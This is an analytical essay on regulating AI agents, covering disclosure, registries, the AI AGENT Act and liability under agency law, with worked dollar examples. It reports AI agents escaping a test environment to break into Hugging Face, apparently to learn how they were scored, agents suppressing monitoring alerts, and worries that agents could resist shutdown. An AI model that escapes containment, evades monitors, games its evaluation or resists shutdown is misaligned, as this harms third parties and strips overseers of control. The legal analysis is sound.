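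Filling in the blanks would not guarantee that anyone read the information. Mik asked in Jotwell whether the average user would study adequate technical information about an agent, and she is probably right that most would not. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises another problem with disclosure, raised by the legal scholar Christoph Busch. He argues that EU consumer law assumes a person evaluates the product information, which is not the case when an agent does the buying. But the main readers of a safety evaluation would be auditors, regulators and large customers, and a wholesaler's software could check an identifier automatically. A message saying that the agent is about to spend $8,000 on 400 lamps, with a button to stop it, would help the user more than a long technical report.

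### What lawmakers have taken up

In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would regulate consumer agents that act for people on large online platforms. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) said in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* that he wanted comments before formally introducing the bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would keep a registry of approved agents. Only registered agents could use the platforms on a person's behalf, according to the office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user, who could withdraw the agent's authority. The agent could not pass that authority on without the user's express consent.

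The draft also tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to identify technical standards for authentication, or to develop them if none exist. These would include auditable ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The standards come close to the identifiers and logs that Kolt endorses. But the activity records would go to the user, who could order the agent to delete them, so they would help her more than an outsider such as the buyer of a counterfeit lamp.

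A House bill from September 2026 is aimed more at outsiders. Two representatives introduced it after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the bill would give NIST a year to write standards that help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

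Kevin Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registration scheme that would rely on incentives instead of a government mandate. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would record defined attributes and bring legal protections, to encourage people to join. Full registration would also require a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and an agreed way to resolve disputes. Someone planning fraud has little reason to join any voluntary scheme unless banks and shops refuse to deal with unregistered agents. That refusal would bring back the danger of concentrated power.

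Kolt cites binding articles of the European Union's AI Act on documentation, record-keeping and transparency as a possible way to make companies disclose more. Most of them apply only to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The EU has postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that runs a lamp shop would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

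Article 50, which Kolt also cites, took effect in August 2026. Among other things, it requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Forkast (2026) reported that in the first five weeks, no enforcement action had targeted the behaviour of agents. The article should help a customer who chats with the shop's agent about a faulty lamp, but it would do little for the wholesaler if the agent places its order through software with no person on the other end.

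## Who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm?

Kolt's third principle, liability, is meant to compensate the people an AI agent harms and to give those who build and run agents a reason to take care. If a shop's AI agent orders counterfeit lamps, an activity log might show that it opened a warning about them first, but someone would still need to refund the customers. The law can encourage care partly by putting pressure on a human agent, who has wages, a licence and a reputation to lose, but an AI agent has none of these.

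### Why rewards and penalties fail on the agent itself

An employer can motivate a shop manager with a share of the profits and deter her with the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. These methods work because she cares what happens to her. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote in 2019 that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Prison and public shame may not deter them either. A user can switch software off, but that may be expensive once a business depends on it, and some researchers worry that capable agents could resist being switched off.

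A developer could try to build self-interest into an AI agent. The philosopher Matthew Oliver found this idea ironic, because an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, and agency law exists to solve that problem. An agent that valued its own freedom would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because they target motives and an AI agent may instead lack competence. A bonus might discourage a chief executive from enriching herself at the shareholders' expense, but it wouldn't stop an AI customer-service agent from misstating a company's policy when nothing in its training resembled the question.

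Another option is to make AI agents legal persons with their own assets, which would at least give victims someone to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, she writes, but they act through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human responsible for it. Fining a company works because people in it care about its money. Incentives for AI agents likewise have to reach people and firms, and Kolt asks which of them should be liable, in what circumstances, and by what standard of care.

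### Many hands

Several parties contribute to what an AI agent does, including the developer, the deployer and the user. Computer ethicists call this the "many hands" problem, a term that Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. If the shop's agent sells counterfeit lamps, the developer can blame the user's vague instruction, the user can blame the product, and both can blame the agent. Kolt cites research suggesting that companies may spread responsibility on purpose.

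One option is to hold whoever controlled the agent liable. Courts already apply a similar rule to human workers. An employer is generally liable for wrongs an employee commits at work, but not for those of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job. Oliver warned that applying this rule to AI would create a perverse incentive, because operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

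Oliver's warning is sound, though the existing rule is somewhat stricter than it suggests. Under § 7.07 of the Restatement, which Kolt omits from his discussion of liability, an employee is an agent whose principal controls *or has the right to control* how he works. An employer who neglects to supervise an employee therefore remains liable. The warning applies more strongly to a firm that builds an agent nobody can supervise and then describes it as autonomous.

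Kolt suggests a more pragmatic test based on each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. A court or legislator could look at who had the safety-test results, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the money and technical skill to act.

### An illustration

In a hypothetical case, an agent that runs a shop has a 10 percent chance of causing a supplier an $80,000 loss, so the expected loss is $8,000. Safeguards would cut the chance to 2 percent and the expected loss to $1,600, saving $6,400. The developer, a rich company, can add them for $2,000. The user, who has only $20,000 in assets, could get the same result by paying someone $10,000 to check the agent's work. The precautions are therefore worth their cost only if the developer takes them.

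Under a control test, both the user and the developer can argue that the agent ran the shop by itself. If the court agrees, the supplier gets nothing and neither party has a reason to pay for safeguards. If the court instead finds that the user was in control because she gave the instructions, the supplier recovers at most $20,000, which is all she owns. Safeguards would lower her expected liability only from $2,000 to $400, so she wouldn't buy them even at the developer's cost of $2,000. Kolt's criterion favors holding the developer liable, both to prevent the loss and to compensate the supplier. Facing the full $80,000, the developer would spend $2,000 on safeguards to lower its expected liability by $6,400, and could pay the supplier if the loss happened anyway.

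Now suppose that the developer is a start-up with $5,000. It can still prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but the user has more money to repair the harm, so the two halves of the criterion favor making different parties liable. Kolt doesn't say how to weigh them. Making the start-up liable wouldn't give it enough reason to add the safeguards, because its expected liability is only $500. Making both parties liable would raise the supplier's recovery to $25,000 at most.

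Compulsory insurance could work better. If the premium equalled the expected loss, the start-up would need $8,000 for cover without safeguards, which it couldn't afford, or $3,600 for safeguards and cover together. The insurer would have to know whether the safeguards worked, so this solution depends on visibility.

### When should someone be liable?

Kolt finds agency law more helpful for determining when liability should arise. Under § 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if she authorised it or later ratified it. For example, a shopkeeper might authorise a false advertisement by telling her agent to claim that a rival's lamps catch fire, or ratify one by keeping it running after she discovers it.

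Section 7.05 goes further by making a principal liable for harm caused by her own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt proposes that lawmakers create a similar rule for firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A developer that trained a shop agent carelessly could then be liable even if it never told the agent to deceive anyone.

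A rule modelled only on § 7.05 would still leave a business better off with an AI agent than with an employee, because an employer can be liable under § 7.07 without being negligent itself. The rule would fall short of the principle Kolt quotes from Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, that people should not get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

The Restatement also limits negligence to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. If the law excuses harm that nobody could foresee, firms might face the least liability for the least predictable agents. But a firm cannot guard against a danger it cannot anticipate, so holding it liable would compensate victims without helping it decide which precautions to take.

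### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside a test environment broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta said this was one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

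Bonta also writes that the models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with his claim that the attack was foreseeable if foreseeability concerns the kind of harm rather than the exact sequence of events, as it usually does in negligence law. A developer that saw agents commit fraud in 2 of every 100 test shops could foresee fraud without knowing which shop would be next. On this view, Kolt's worry applies mainly to new kinds of harm, since a firm that knows its agents are unpredictable has a reason to contain them. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, the business consultant Jorge Monroy warns companies that jurors may similarly treat unexpected AI conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

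OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point might support a complaint about selective enforcement, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

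The break-in also complicates Kolt's point about competence, because the agents were highly competent at something they should not have been doing. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

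However, the case is a fairly easy test of his liability principle. OpenAI developed and ran the agents itself, so there is no customer to share the blame, and it was able to prevent the harm and had the resources to repair it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. Because this is not an ordinary claim for damages, a victory could deter other firms without compensating Hugging Face.

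### How careful must the agent be?

Kolt draws the standard of care from § 8.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which requires a human agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. An agent with special skills or knowledge must meet a higher standard. By analogy, an AI agent built to prepare tax returns would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose assistant doing the same task.

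Kolt thinks holding specialised agents to a higher standard sounds reasonable but could backfire. Rich developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building them to escape that standard, and leave the work to poorer companies whose agents would be less reliable and less safe. It is unclear how large this effect would be, since customers might pay more for an agent whose maker accepts greater responsibility. Lawmakers could also weaken the incentive by tying the standard to the task, so that a general-purpose assistant marketed for tax returns would have to do them as well as a specialised one.

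Section 8.08 sets out a duty that an agent owes to his principal, so it is a natural model for a user whose own agent loses her money. It fits the supplier in the illustration less well, because the supplier never hired the agent.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. In the illustration, a 2 percent chance of an $80,000 loss remains after the developer has paid for safeguards. Either negligence or strict liability can induce a solvent developer to buy the safeguards, but the rules differ in who bears the loss if they fail. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe the supplier nothing. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the developer would have to compensate the supplier.

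### Are these just old questions about software?

Deborah DeMott, who as Reporter led the drafting of the Restatement, objects to applying the vocabulary of agency law to AI in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Eliza Mik summarises her argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). Like the Restatement, DeMott treats agentic AI as a tool, however complex it becomes, and not as the legal agent of its developer or user. She warns that borrowing selectively from agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology" from the rules that give it meaning. Kolt partly answers this by saying that he uses agency law only as a lens, but his use of § 8.08 shows how easily a duty that an agent owes to his principal can become a general standard for harm to anyone.

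Still, DeMott thinks some agency doctrines could provide "anchor points for liability". One is apparent authority, which binds a principal when her own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent may act for her. Suppose a shop presents an AI agent to customers as its sales assistant, and the agent offers a refund that the owner told it not to. The customer cannot see those instructions, so the owner should have to honour the refund.

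Mik replies that the doctrine may be redundant, because if the agent is a tool, the business that uses it is responsible anyway. She also doubts that the doctrine would always fit, because it requires the customer to perceive two parties, a principal and an agent. Someone who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably sees only Amazon. The doctrine fits even less well if the software works invisibly or if two AI agents deal with each other.

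*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, supports her. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar ruling from June 2026, in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves. Neither system was an AI agent in Kolt's sense, since both only supplied information, but a company could try the same excuses for an agent that spends money.

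DeMott and Mik also differ over how to treat an AI agent's knowledge. Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing the material facts that her agent knows. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI could simplify lawsuits, although it could also treat a firm as knowing everything its software had processed. Mik urges caution because "knowledge" in a neural network is hard to extract. A court might not need to extract it, however. In the counterfeit-lamp example, the log shows that the agent opened the warning, so the court would only have to decide whether to treat the shopkeeper as knowing what was on that page.

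In her earlier Jotwell review of Kolt's article, Mik argued that AI agents are software, and that liability for them raises familiar questions about who programmed or used a program badly. She also asked whether people who give their payment details to such an unpredictable technology deserve protection. That is a reasonable question about users, but the supplier in the illustration took no such risk.

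Maarten Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs refinement rather than an overhaul. Courts already deal with uncertain causes, as in medical malpractice cases where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law generally imposes strict liability, whereas a design-defect claim usually requires something closer to proof of carelessness.

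A middle position is to classify the interaction instead of the software. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". Ordinary rules on defects and warnings would apply to pure tool use, and the control test that courts use for independent contractors would apply to collaborative planning. The same shop agent could therefore fall under different rules depending on how its user worked with it.

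### What the law now provides

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as Air Canada tried to, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. In the illustration, this means the developer and the user could still blame each other, though not the agent.

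The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some victims. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and includes software, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defective AI system without proof of negligence. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive compensates individuals for injury, property damage and lost data, not for purely financial losses, and it excludes property used only for business, so it would not compensate the supplier who lost $80,000. Manufacturers also generally have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so part of Kolt's problem with foreseeability remains.

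Carolina Rossini, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), sees remaining gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models. Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* that several US senators from both parties want to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when the models are misused.

### Should firms that keep records pay less?

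Liability can discourage the openness that visibility requires. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude it is safer not to look for such problems, or not to publish them.

One response is a safe harbour, which reduces liability for firms that meet certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they published specified information about their models' design and limits. It would apply only to tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients, and it would not protect developers who act recklessly. Werbach's registration scheme also offers legal protections in return for information. Kolt cites a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect outside researchers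 who test AI systems.

A safe harbour for logging would have to outweigh the legal cost of keeping logs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a supplier who has lost $80,000 through the developer's fault has a 40 percent chance of proving it without logs and a 90 percent chance with them. The developer's expected payment is $32,000 if it keeps no logs and $72,000 if it does. Capping damages at $35,000 for developers that keep logs would reduce the expected payment with logs to $31,500, just enough to make logging worthwhile. But a supplier who won would then recover $45,000 less than it lost.

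Lawmakers could instead penalise missing records. If courts presumed fault whenever a developer could not produce logs, and the developer had no other way to rebut the presumption, it would expect to pay $80,000 without logs and $72,000 with them, so it would have a reason to keep them. Suppliers who won would recover their full losses. But a storage failure could make a small developer lose a case it deserved to win, so the presumption would need clear rules on what to record and how long to keep it.
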